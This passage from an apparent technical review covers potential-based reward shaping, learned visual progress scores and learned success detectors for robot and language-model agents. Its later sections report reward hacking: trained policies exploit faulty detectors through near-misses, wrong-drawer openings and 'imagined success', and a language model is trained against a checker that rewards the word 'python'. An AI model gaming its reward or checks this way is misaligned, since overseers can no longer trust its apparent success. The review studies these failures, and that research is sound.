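That is about as much as reaching the goal, counting both the task reward and the bonuses on the way.

In episodes that ran to the time limit, the trained agents collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses, while the six-action loop would have given them about 6.4. They had evidently found loops that gave larger bonuses, probably with longer straight stretches and fewer turns. On LavaCrossing, only 7.7 percent of early episodes ended in lava, the lowest rate of any condition, presumably because dying would have ended the bonuses.

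### Runs that looped and never learned

Potential-based shaping removes the gain from such loops, but some agents still got stuck in them. On SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, and almost all of their training episodes ran to the time limit. The other seven runs had an average success rate of about 0.93 over training, close to the 0.94 with the task reward alone. The low mean in the table therefore comes from the three failed runs, not from slower learning in general.

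The three failures with shaping could be due to chance. If three failures fell at random among the 20 runs with and without shaping, all three would be in the shaped group about one time in ten. The pre-registered comparison of the two conditions was also not significant (p = 0.22).

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′), which is the difference between the shaping reward and the plain gain. It is positive when the potential is negative. An agent that turns on the spot at the start earns 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over a whole episode. An agent that succeeds in 20 steps earns only about 0.1 from this term.

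With discounting, turning on the spot has no advantage over walking to the goal. Turning forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, and walking to the goal earns the same shaping total plus the task reward. In the failed runs, however, episodes that timed out collected higher undiscounted totals (2.51 to 2.77) than the few that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). PPO does not maximise the undiscounted total, but the software normalised the rewards, so the exact guarantee of potential-based shaping did not hold.

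To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential in every non-terminal state and trained ten more agents with the same random seeds. Turning on the spot now brought a small penalty instead of a small reward. Two of the ten agents still never learned. One had the same seed as an earlier failure, and the other had a seed that had worked before.

So the failure can occur without a positive per-step term. There were too few runs to tell whether removing the term made the failure any less likely. Without it, the average success rate was 0.04 lower than with the original potential, with a 95 percent interval from 0.38 lower to 0.31 higher.

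A drawback of the shift is that it subtracts 1 from the reward for the final step into the goal, so that step earns only about 0.03 in a 20-step episode. After 500,000 steps, half the runs still succeeded in less than 5 percent of training episodes, compared with three of ten runs under the original potential.

The cause of the loops is unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from a small view, or that reward normalisation may give the shaping reward the wrong scale. They used the same PPO configuration for every reward, so a different configuration might also have avoided the problem.

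Even an ideal potential may not help PPO much. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a simulated trading game whose optimal value function can be calculated exactly. With that function as the potential, an action's average reward falls with the square of its distance from the optimum. The paper compares this reward with the original in five pairs of runs. Shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, but the 95 percent interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of the five pairs improved. Single-step rewards also varied about 75 percent more with shaping, which may have hidden the better average signal.

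### Adding a constant to the potential

Shifting the potential by 1 made no detectable difference to PPO's average success rate. In Q-learning, adding a constant to the potential can determine whether the agent learns anything within the training budget because, as Wiewiora showed, the potential acts as the initial Q-values.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, studied the simplest case, a constant b added to every reward. In a task that never ends, this shifts every true value by b/(1 − γ). If b is negative, a network whose estimates start near zero is too optimistic. Each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it tries others. In a grid maze, a negative constant helped Q-learning more than a standard bonus for rarely visited cells did. A positive constant makes the network underestimate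 untried actions, which is useful when a policy has to learn from fixed recordings and can't test its estimates.

In a task that ends, the same constant can change the optimal policy, because longer episodes collect it more often. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Müller and Kudenko, makes this point and puts the constant into the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to every shaping reward except the last. The terminal state's potential stays at zero, which cancels the constant's effect on the optimal policy.

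They choose b by looking at the first update. If all estimates start at Q₀, an action's estimate rises when

reward + γQ₀ > Q₀,

or when the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Steps towards the goal should pass this test and other steps should fail it. The matching shift is therefore

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where r is the ordinary reward per step. In a task with no step reward and γ = 0.95, estimates that start at 1 call for b = 0.05. This lowers the potential by exactly 1, which cancels the starting value.

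Müller and Kudenko tested the rule in a grid where the potential was based on the exact distance to the goal. They tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1, with five runs for each combination of starting value and shift. When the goal gave the only reward, no shift except the matching one led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The potential ranked the cells perfectly in every case, so the failures came entirely from a constant that is irrelevant under the 1999 theorem.

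A large shift causes problems at the end of an episode. In a second version of the grid, every step earned −1, so with a starting value of 0 the matching shift was b = 1. This shift lowers the potential by 20, so ending an episode earns roughly 20. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at the time limit, so timeouts earned roughly 20 too. Some runs converged very quickly, while others kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

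*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* then tests DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, on two standard control tasks with ten runs per setting and γ = 0.99. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 per step for keeping a pole upright on a cart, and the potential was higher the closer the pole was to vertical. Shaping sped up learning and led to a better policy when b was zero or negative, but performance stayed close to zero when b was positive. (The paper's shorter conference version gives the opposite signs, but the signs in the full version agree with the formula.) In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 per step until an underpowered car reaches a hilltop, and the potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 was best.

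Müller and Kudenko explain these results by the need to offset the constant step reward. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the shift rewards ending an episode. At γ = 0.99, b = 1 lowers the potential by 100, so ending an episode immediately earns about 100. This would hurt in Cart Pole, where an ending before the time limit means the pole has fallen or the cart has left its range, and help in Mountain Car, where it means the car has reached the top. The two experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

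All of these shift experiments used a potential that grows exponentially, because an ordinary positive potential can penalise slow progress. A forward step earns a negative shaping reward if the gain is smaller than

Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ.

If a robot opens a drawer at a steady pace over 500 steps, its score rises by 0.002 per step. With γ = 0.99, every step after the score passes about 0.2 earns a negative shaping reward. Standing still would earn even less, but a learner whose estimates start at zero may prefer actions it has not tried. Müller and Kudenko therefore raise 32 to the power of the original potential. The smallest gain that earns a positive reward is then about 0.003 at every stage for this discount factor. That is more than the slow robot gains in a step, so it would need a larger base or longer steps.

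Bahrpeyma recommends tuning the constant. For a robot with a sparse success signal and a network that starts near zero, the formula implies leaving the progress score unchanged. If the designer also adds a penalty of 0.01 per step to encourage speed, the formula gives b = 0.01, which subtracts 1 from the score at γ = 0.99. The potential then runs from −1 to 0, as it did in the lava room, and breaking the handle at a score of 0.2 would give a shaping reward of 0.8.

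## Simulated robot experiments with an exact success signal

Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed their potentials from exact positions on a map. In several studies of simulated robot arms, the score is computed from camera images instead, while the simulator checks exactly whether the task is done. Because the success signal is correct, a failure to learn must come from the visual score, the learning algorithm or too little training.

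### From image pairs to a potential

The most direct test of a learned visual potential is VLM-PBRS (vision-language model potential-based reward shaping), which Müller and Kudenko introduced in June 2026. The robot first explores for 10,000 steps without visual guidance while the software saves camera images. Every 4,000 steps after that, the software draws 20 random pairs of saved images and uses a vision-language model to judge which image in each pair is closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer." The prompt instructs the model to describe what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then answer 0 for the first image, 1 for the second or −1 for no difference. A run of a million steps collects about 5,000 labels.

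A smaller network learns a score f for each image from these labels, with the same kind of ranking loss that Krack and colleagues use. A lead of 1 over another image corresponds to a probability of 73 percent of being closer to the goal. The score f can be any number, so the software converts it into a bounded potential:

Φ = 0.9 × σ(f),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in MVR and SRPO. A score of 0 gives a potential of 0.45, and a score of 2 gives about 0.79. The potential is zero at the end of an episode. After each round of labels, the software retrains the score network and recomputes the shaping rewards in its stored experience, the step that Bahrpeyma questioned.

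Müller and Kudenko used four tasks from Meta-World, a collection of tabletop tasks for a simulated arm, and three from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. The policy received the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, and only the potential depended on images. They trained the policy with SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages some randomness in the actions.

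In these tasks, the robot receives a success reward of 1 for every step the target object is in its goal position, and an episode ends only at the time limit (500 steps in Meta-World, 280 in Franka Kitchen). A robot that opens a drawer at step 50 and keeps it open therefore collects a discounted total of about 60, while the potential never exceeds 0.9. Once the robot has succeeded a few times, the success reward easily outweighs a bad potential. A task that gives this reward only once per episode would be a harder test.

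### Results on seven tasks

Each method had five runs per task. The performance measure was the discounted success reward, which is higher when the robot finishes sooner. The label accuracies come from a separate check on 100 images per task from expert attempts.

| Task | Label accuracy | Learning with the potential, compared with success alone |
|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 59.4% | Much faster, and faster than a hand-written dense reward |
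| Window-open | 54.7% | Much faster |
| Drawer-open | 47.7% | Slightly better |
| Door-open | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Microwave | 75.3% | Better, but slower and less reliable than in Meta-World |
| Top-burner | 70.2% | Better, but slower and less reliable than in Meta-World |
| Light-switch | 60.4% | Better, but slower and less reliable than in Meta-World |

On button-press and window-open, all runs that used the potential approached the optimal policy within 200,000 steps. With the success signal alone, runs that reached the goal by luck quickly learned the task, but many others never reached it in a million steps and so received no reward.

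This split makes an average over five runs hard to interpret. If all five shaped runs succeed and none of the unshaped runs do, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.008 in an exact test). If two of the unshaped runs succeed, p rises to 0.17. Five successes out of five are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 percent. Five runs are enough to detect the large gains on the easier tasks, but not to establish the slight gains on drawer-open and door-open.

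Besides the reward, the comparison also changed how much experience the software stored, which was the latest 200,000 steps for the visual methods and the latest million for success alone. If a robot first succeeds after 600,000 steps, that success makes up three times as large a share of the smaller store, so the algorithm learns from it more often. This probably favored the shaped runs, though it cannot explain how they first reached the goal.

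### Why 55 percent accuracy can be enough

Learning was fast on window-open even though the accuracy of 54.7 percent was barely better than guessing. A bias towards the second image may explain this. Across the four Meta-World tasks, the vision-language model chose the second image in 81 to 94 percent of comparisons, whichever order the images were in. If it chooses the second image in both orders, the two labels contradict each other and roughly cancel in training. Müller and Kudenko note that this pulls scores together instead of putting them in the wrong order.

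The useful information is in the comparisons where the model chose the first image. Each task had 10,000 comparisons, and always choosing the second image would have been right in 4,950 of them. Each correct choice of the first image adds one to this number, and each wrong one subtracts one. On window-open, the model was right about 5,470 times overall and chose the first image 639 times, so about 580 of those 639 choices, or roughly 90 percent, were correct.

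The same calculation gives about three-quarters for button-press, slightly under half for door-open and about a third for drawer-open. These figures fit the training results better than the overall accuracies do. They also suggest that the drawer-open potential pointed slightly the wrong way, if the labels during training resembled those in the check. The training labels may have been different, because the training images came from the robot's own attempts, which look different from an expert's.

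### The same score as a direct bonus

Müller and Kudenko also tested RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns a score from the same kind of labels but uses it directly as the reward. To make the comparison fair, they added the success reward to RL-VLM-F. Its score then acts as a bonus with a weight of 1, and the method differs from VLM-PBRS mainly in that it does not subtract the previous score.

The direct bonus helped about as much as the potential on window-open and microwave, but it hurt learning on button-press, top-burner and light-switch. Label accuracy doesn't predict which tasks suffered, since labels were 70.2 percent accurate on top-burner, where the bonus hurt, and only 54.7 percent accurate on window-open, where it helped. Müller and Kudenko report that on the two tasks with chance-level labels, the direct bonus pushed returns below those with the success signal alone, but the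 potential did not.

They attribute the damage to labelling errors that led the robot to suboptimal policies. The bonus may have changed the optimal policy less than this suggests. It lies between 0 and 1, and success adds 1 per step. Suppose the score is 0.9 when the gripper rests beside the button and 0.3 when it holds the button down. Resting earns 0.9 per step and pressing earns 1.3, so pressing is still better in the long run. But before the robot has ever pressed the button, its estimated return for resting beside it is already about 90, and any exploration that moves it away reduces its reward. If the same score were used as a potential, the robot would lose 0.009 per step by resting.

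*MARVL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two other visual methods, FuRL and Relay, on eight Meta-World tasks with sparse rewards. Both explored better than standard reinforcement learning but often got stuck at suboptimal performance.

### Training with every label wrong

To find out how much label quality matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model on the door-open task with a program that uses the true positions. The program picks the image in which the door is closer to its goal position. If the door is in the same position in both images, it picks the one in which the gripper is closer to the handle. It then flips each label with a fixed probability, which sets the label accuracy. They trained 20 robots at each accuracy level.

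The robots learned faster when the labels were more accurate, and the benefit was clear from 60 percent accuracy upwards. Below 50 percent, they tended to do worse early in training than robots trained on the success signal alone. But they still learned the task, even when every label was wrong, and by the end they outperformed those robots.

With every label wrong, the potential is highest when the door is shut and the gripper is far away, so each step towards the handle earns a negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that this can still help because it makes exploration more efficient, even if the exploration doesn't lead towards the goal. A finding by Krack and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. When they collected data for their own reward model, a robot taking independent random actions mostly stayed in one place, and they had to repeat each action several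 times to cover more space. A robot that has only received zero reward moves in much the same way. Any potential rewards it for moving in a consistent direction, and regular retraining keeps changing that direction.

A second possible explanation, unrelated to direction, is optimism in the value estimates. A potential around 0.45 subtracts about 0.0045 from the reward at every step that leaves the potential unchanged. This makes the estimates for untried actions slightly too high, as did the negative constant that Sun and colleagues tested. The smaller store of experience may also have helped. A run with a constant potential of 0.45 and the same storage would separate these explanations, because it would keep the optimism but remove the direction.

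Random flips are also a mild kind of error. If 60 percent of the labels for a pair of images are correct, the best fit still gives the better image the higher score, but by a smaller margin (about 0.4). With enough labels, any accuracy above 50 percent produces a roughly correct ranking. A vision-language model makes systematic errors, such as mistaking a closed drawer for an open one under certain lighting, and more labels would not correct them. So 60 percent accuracy in this test is not equivalent to 60 percent accuracy from a vision-language model.

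### A potential trained on hand-written rewards

Krack and colleagues trained their model, Rewarding DINO, before policy learning and then kept it fixed. It takes a written goal and two images, one from a camera on the gripper and one from a camera overlooking the scene. Two frozen, pretrained networks, one for images and one for text, process these inputs, and a small trainable network combines their outputs into one score.

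The training data came from 24 Meta-World tasks and a simulated task of picking up a cube, with 770 attempts and about 810,000 images. An expert program controlled the robot until the task was solved. The robot then took random actions until the task was no longer solved, and the expert program resumed control, so the data include many setbacks. The model learned to rank the two moments in a pair by each task's hand-written reward.

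On new attempts at the same tasks, the score ranked more than 80 percent of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was much worse at ordering neighbouring moments in random attempts, which resemble early training, than in expert ones. Pairwise accuracy fell to 51 percent on closing a drawer, a task that was not in the training data, although part of the drop comes from that task's true reward being nearly all-or-nothing.

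Krack and colleagues trained policies on eight of the tasks that the model had seen, including some on which its scores were poor. They compared a reward of success plus the potential with success alone and with the hand-written dense reward. Each run used PPO with default settings for at most a million steps, and counted as solved once its policy succeeded in ten test attempts in a row.

The success signal alone was enough for a few tasks, such as closing a window. Most of the others needed either the dense reward or the visual potential. PPO did not solve the assembly task with any of the rewards. Since the hand-written reward failed there too, we can conclude little about the visual potential from this result. The cause may be PPO's settings or the training limit.

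The test for "solved" was fairly lenient because it was repeated every 50,000 steps. A policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of passing a single test, but if it stays at that level for all 20 tests, it has about a 90 percent chance of passing at least one. A solved run therefore does not imply a fully reliable policy. The same test was used for all three rewards, so its leniency doesn't bias the comparison.

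These experiments show that an image-based score, used as a potential alongside the exact success signal, can provide much of the benefit of a hand-written reward. The model learned from the hand-written rewards of the same tasks, so the experiments don't test a new task for which nobody has written a reward. They also don't test what happens when the potential is badly wrong.

### Visual rewards that are not potentials

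Other simulated studies combine an exact success signal with a visual reward that lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to estimate how far apart two frames are in a successful video, as a fraction of the video's length, with negative labels for reversed pairs. During policy training, the reward is the model's output for each pair of neighbouring frames, plus a weighted success reward.

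This reward resembles potential-based shaping, but it has no discount factor and does not use a running score, so errors can add up when the robot moves back and forth. With 100 videos per task and eight runs per method, the simulated robot trained on it nearly always succeeded on nine of ten Meta-World tasks after 200,000 steps. The reward also beat the hand-written dense reward on nine of the ten. Liu and colleagues think this is because the hand-written rewards give little guidance before the gripper touches the object.

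In one variation without the reversed pairs, the model could only predict forward progress and counted failed grasps as partial success. Performance dropped sharply on a basketball task and on pushing an object with a stick. Although the success signal was exact throughout, it did not make up for the faulty progress reward within the available training.

Luo and colleagues also tested their visual bonus with only a success signal, on four Meta-World tasks with five runs each. The average success rate was 55 percent, compared with 48 percent for the hand-written dense reward without visual guidance. Success was higher than with the dense reward on hammering (90 percent versus 20 percent) but lower on pushing a block backwards (zero versus 60 percent). The comparison did not include the success signal alone, so the failure on pushing could come from a misleading bonus or from the lack of a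 dense reward.

Visual progress scores do much worse when they are the entire reward. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared five such scores with a success-only reward on 75 simulated tasks, using PPO and three runs per task. Policies trained on the success-only reward succeeded in 8.8 percent of attempts on average. Those trained on visual scores averaged between 4.4 and 11.8 percent, depending on the score, and only one of the five scores beat the success-only reward.

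The paper's own method reached 49.0 percent. It divides each task into steps, gives each step its own progress formula and uses a vision-language model only to confirm that a step is complete. The formulas use exact positions from the simulator, and a language model could revise them up to five times if training went badly, so the result doesn't compare two ways of using the same visual score. It still suggests that current visual models are better at confirming a completed step than at scoring progress through a whole task.

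### Potentials for language-model agents

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a progress score to language models that act in simulated worlds. The agents use text commands, with no robot video, to do household chores in ALFWorld and school science experiments in ScienceWorld. The success signal is again exact, because the environment reports whether the agent has completed the task, and success gives a reward of 10.

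For each task, a pretrained model reads the task description and one successful attempt and writes a list of milestones with values from 0 to 1. If the task is to put a mug on a shelf, finding the mug might be worth 0.1 and picking it up 0.25. A frozen vision-language model then judges which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's value is the potential.

The reward at each step is the success reward plus the usual shaping term, with γ = 0.99. But when Zhao and colleagues add up these rewards, they discount by γρ, with ρ = 0.95, or about 0.94 per step. The potentials no longer cancel, and each later situation contributes

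γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)^{k−1} Φ

to the total, where k is the number of steps until the agent reaches it. This favors attempts that make progress early and keep it. They also leave a non-zero potential at the end of the attempt, and they state that their method does not guarantee the original optimal policy.

With this discounting, a hand that hovers at the drawer handle forever, at 0.8, loses only 0.13 in total instead of 0.8. If success earns 1, trying to finish is better than hovering only when the chance of success is above about 34 percent. A success reward of 10 lowers this threshold to about 6 percent, which removes most of the distortion but not all of it.

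Zhao and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. They trained three language models in both environments, with three runs each. The potential-based method had a higher success rate in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.1 percentage points (range 3.1 to 8.3). The largest gain, in ScienceWorld, was from 66.4 to 74.7 percent.

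Some of the gains may come from giving each action its own credit rather than from the potential, since standard GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. The experiments also didn't include a run with ρ = 1, where the intermediate potentials cancel, so the results don't show whether breaking the guarantee helped.

### Does a wrong potential cost only time?

Müller and Kudenko argue that inaccurate labels can only reduce the gain in learning speed, whereas a direct reward can make the final policy worse. They also acknowledge that a wrong potential could make learning slower than with no shaping. The 1999 theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that a neural network will learn it, so the claim that inaccurate labels affect only learning speed needs experimental support.

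Few of the runs in these studies show how an inaccurate potential affects learning when the shaping preserves the optimal policy. The most direct evidence is the corruption test at accuracies below 50 percent, but it covers only one task, one learning algorithm and a success reward that far outweighs the potential. The runs with chance-level labels, five each on drawer-open and door-open, are weaker evidence. Krack and colleagues used a mostly accurate potential, and the other methods do not use potentials in a form that preserves the optimal policy. The shaped runs that got stuck in the grid rooms had an accurate potential, and they may have got stuck by chance.

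A training limit also makes it hard to distinguish a slow run from one that will never succeed. Suppose the first success comes at a random time, after a million steps on average, and training stops at a million. About 37 percent of runs will end without any success. If a bad potential doubles the average wait, that rises to 61 percent. The potential has only delayed success, but the delay appears in the results as a higher failure rate. With 20 runs per condition, the typical outcome would be 13 successes against 8, which is not a significant difference (p is about 0.2). With five runs, it would be 3 against 2.

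Even with a perfect potential, shaping can appear to fail because of the agent's initial value estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* uses the exact optimal value function as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. With initial value estimates of zero, the agent learned the route quickly. With initial estimates of 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. Tabular Q-learning eventually converges under standard conditions, so the initial estimates only delay learning here. SAC and PPO with neural networks have no such general guarantee.

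A stronger test would use several tasks that give the success reward only once, include potentials with systematic visual errors, and give every method the same storage. It would also train well past the point where most unshaped runs succeed and report how many runs have succeeded at each stage, as Krack and colleagues do. If the runs with a wrong potential eventually caught up, the wrong potential would only have slowed learning. If some kept failing however long training lasted, a wrong potential could also prevent learning in practice, even though the optimal policy had not changed.

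## Tests of learned success detectors

On a physical robot, the success signal usually comes from a success detector instead of a simulator's exact check. The invariance theorem applies to whatever reward the detector gives, so if the detector accepts near-misses, potential-based shaping leaves the incentive to produce them unchanged.

### When a near-miss pays better

Suppose a drawer sticks near the end of its travel. Opening it fully takes 40 steps and works 60 percent of the time, and the detector accepts a fully open drawer 95 percent of the time. Stopping just short takes 20 steps and works 95 percent of the time. The robot gets one try per attempt, and the detector accepts a share q of the near-misses. With γ = 0.99, the expected returns are

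full opening: 0.99^40 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 0.381

near-miss: 0.99^20 × 0.95 × q ≈ 0.777q.

The near-miss therefore has the higher return once q is above about 0.49. At q = 0.8 its return is 0.62, which is higher by 0.24. Shaping subtracts the starting potential from both returns, so the difference stays at 0.24 whatever the progress model outputs.

Getting better at the real task doesn't remove the problem. Even if full opening worked every time, the near-miss would yield a higher return at any q above 0.82, because it takes half as long.

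A detector's average record on near-misses can be a poor guide to q. If a detector accepts only 10 percent of recorded near-misses, all of them cases in which the gripper hides the gap, a policy that learns to leave its gripper there can raise q to nearly 1. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models trained against faulty answer-checkers. In one experiment, training with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. The model did not learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time, because the advantage was too small. This fits the arithmetic above, since a model that usually answers correctly gains little by switching to a trick that is rewarded half the time.

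### One mistaken frame

A detector that checks every frame has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly reports success in 2 percent of frames, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false completion in 50 frames is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

Keeping that chance at 1 percent would require an error rate of about one frame in 5,000.

Errors in video are rarely independent, because neighbouring frames look alike. If errors come in runs of ten frames, 50 frames give only five separate chances of a false positive, and the probability of at least one falls from 64 percent to about 10 percent. A common precaution is to require several positive frames in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three would cut the 64 percent to about 0.04 percent. This does not help when a misleading view lasts, such as when a gripper stays in front of the gap.

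Random errors reward every behaviour, so they mostly reduce the differences in reward between behaviours. Without them, trying to open the sticky drawer fully is worth 0.38 and doing nothing is worth 0. With a 2 percent error rate per frame, doing nothing for 50 frames is worth about 0.52, and trying is worth about 0.63 if a failed try ends the attempt. The advantage of trying falls from 0.38 to 0.12.

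### When the progress model also declares success

Tan and colleagues declare success at a progress score of 0.95 so that robots can practise without a person watching. Any error in the score therefore affects both the potential and the success signal. Suppose the gripper hides part of a drawer that is nine-tenths open, and the model outputs 0.96. With an independent success detector, this score might draw the robot to that state early in training, but the robot would receive no success reward there, and its value estimates would eventually correct the mistake. Under the 0.95 rule, the wrong score also triggers the success reward, so the robot gets no evidence of the mistake.

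The threshold can accept near-misses even if the model predicts its training labels perfectly. Those labels rise in even steps from 0 to 1 over the sampled states of a demonstration, so with 100 states, the last five count as complete. If those five show a pen cap clicking into place, a cap that is only resting on the pen may also count as complete.

The cautious update that Tan and colleagues offer for unfamiliar situations helps only when the model's estimates disagree. Suppose the running score is 0.5, and the estimates measured from the start and from the goal are both wrongly 0.96. Because they agree, the update gives them full weight. Even if the frame-to-frame comparison detects no change, the running score halves its distance to 0.96 at every step and passes 0.95 on the sixth.

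### Accuracy on recorded attempts

Tan and colleagues also tested their model on classifying finished attempts. They collected 180 rollouts on real robots, 60 each for stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desktop. Each task had 20 successes, 20 partial successes and 20 failures. With several camera views, the model classified 92.8 percent of the rollouts correctly, compared with 83.9 percent for GPT-5 and 81.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2025. With a single view, it matched GPT-5 at 83.9 percent, so it outperformed GPT-5 only when it had the extra views. They report that the general-purpose models often classified near-misses as successes.

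The test counted a rollout as a success if its final score was above 0.8 and its average score over the last third was above 0.6. Averaging makes this rule fairly robust to a single bad frame, whereas the training rule needs only one score of 0.95. The 92.8 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often the training rule would signal success by mistake.

It also doesn't show how many partial successes the model accepted as successes. The model misjudged 13 rollouts. It accepted 22 percent of the partial successes if all 13 errors were of this kind, and none if it only confused partial successes with failures.

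The classification rule comes from *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which breaks down results by outcome for 36 rollouts of T-shirt folding. The paper's progress model classified 35 correctly. An older model, VLC, classified all 12 successes correctly but misclassified all 12 partial successes and all 12 failures, because its scores were far too high. It would have scored very well on a test set made up mostly of successes.

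Chen and colleagues also trained a version of their model without reversed video. Its error on held-out human demonstrations was slightly lower than the full model's (0.008 against 0.009), but it judged only 30 of the robot's own 36 rollouts correctly. The demonstrations contained almost no setbacks, so testing on them could not show that this version overlooked setbacks.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained *Robometer* on more than a million robot and human recordings to predict progress and, through a separate output, success at each frame. The paper's appendices describe how they labelled success. For each data source, they watched ten recordings, marked when the task was done, and chose a cut-off by which nine of the ten were complete. Every later frame in that source counts as a success. If the ten are typical, about one recording in ten gets success labels too early. The training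 also leaves out frames just before completion because they are visually ambiguous. This avoids some wrong labels, but it also means the success output is trained on few near-misses.

*TOPReward* (2026) tested this output on 279 attempts by low-cost robot arms, of which 150 had succeeded. The output scored 0.930 on ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. The paper's own method scored 0.965 without any reward training, by using the probabilities that a general-purpose vision-language model assigns to possible answers about whether the task is complete.

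Liang and colleagues ran a different test on 30 successful and 70 failed attempts at seven tasks. They flagged failures by looking for inconsistencies in the frame-by-frame scores. Robometer's average F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the next best model. Robometer's scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana.

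*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of these benchmarks, with 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. Most existing recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them short, and people then checked every label. A model scores each episode from 1 to 5, where 4 means one minor requirement is missing and 5 means the task is complete. The researchers tested 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier except their own. Their RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, at 0.665 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. GPT-5 had an average error of 0.811.

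A model can have a low average error of this kind and still be a poor success detector. A model that gave every near-completion a 5 and scored all other episodes correctly would accept every near-completion as a success. If a fifth of the episodes were near-completions, its average error would be 0.2, far lower than that of any model on the benchmark.

### Policies that only appear to succeed

Recorded attempts come from people or from earlier policies. During training, the policy changes to get more reward, including by reaching situations that the detector gets wrong. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured the result on 40 tasks in simulators and on a real arm. The robots began with random actions and learned only from a vision-language model's progress scores, with no success signal. For each task, the researchers compared perceived success, based on the model's highest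 progress score, with true success, based on the highest ground-truth reward the policy achieved.

When GPT-5 or Google's Gemini models provided the reward, most failed policies had high perceived success and low true success. In one example, GPT-5 incorrectly identified a cabinet drawer as fully open. With SOLE-R1, the researchers' own model, failed policies usually had low perceived success as well as low true success, which means the model correctly scored the task as unfinished but gave too little guidance for the robot to learn it. Policies trained on SOLE-R1's scores succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, while those trained on GPT-5's did so on seven.

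Schroeder and colleagues also classified failures by hand in a sample of 100 rollouts. Imagined success was the main error in 42 percent of the failures with GPT-5 and 9 percent of those with SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34 percent, was missing brief events such as a latch releasing. When they retrained SOLE-R1 without its videos of real unskilled behaviour, keeping only artificially reversed footage, policies exploited it much more often.

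Perceived success can look high partly because it is the maximum score over an attempt, so one inflated frame is enough to raise it. A detector that checks every frame has the same problem. The experiments also used the scores directly as rewards, so they don't show what the same errors would do if the scores were used as a potential alongside a correct success signal.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a reward model passes all the usual checks. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17 percent of attempts. In another 14 percent, it failed but pulled the upper drawer further out. The researchers then trained the policy with different rewards and measured the outcomes from the simulator's exact state. The table shows the changes in percentage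 points.

| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's success signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's progress score and success test | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Training on Robometer would have seemed to work to anyone who tracked only the success rate. The difference in wrong-drawer failures between training on Robometer and training on the simulator's signal is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008, with five runs each). When Luo and colleagues ran some of the trained policies on a real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 24 percent for policies trained on Robometer and 10 percent for those trained on the simulator's signal.

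In the third row of the table, the same model supplies both the progress score and the success test, as in the rule by Tan and colleagues. The test ends an attempt when Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. On a related set of drawer attempts, it accepted 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures and only 73 percent of true successes. If both drawers take equally long to open, the wrong one yields more reward once the robot can open it 82 percent as often as the right one. None of these runs used potential-based shaping, but by the theorem, adding it would not change which drawer yields more reward.

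Robometer still looks accurate overall. On the starting policy's attempts, its ROC-AUC for separating successes from failures was 0.850. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures it was only 0.539, little better than guessing. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17 percent of all failures, and the rest were easy to recognise, so the overall figure is

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

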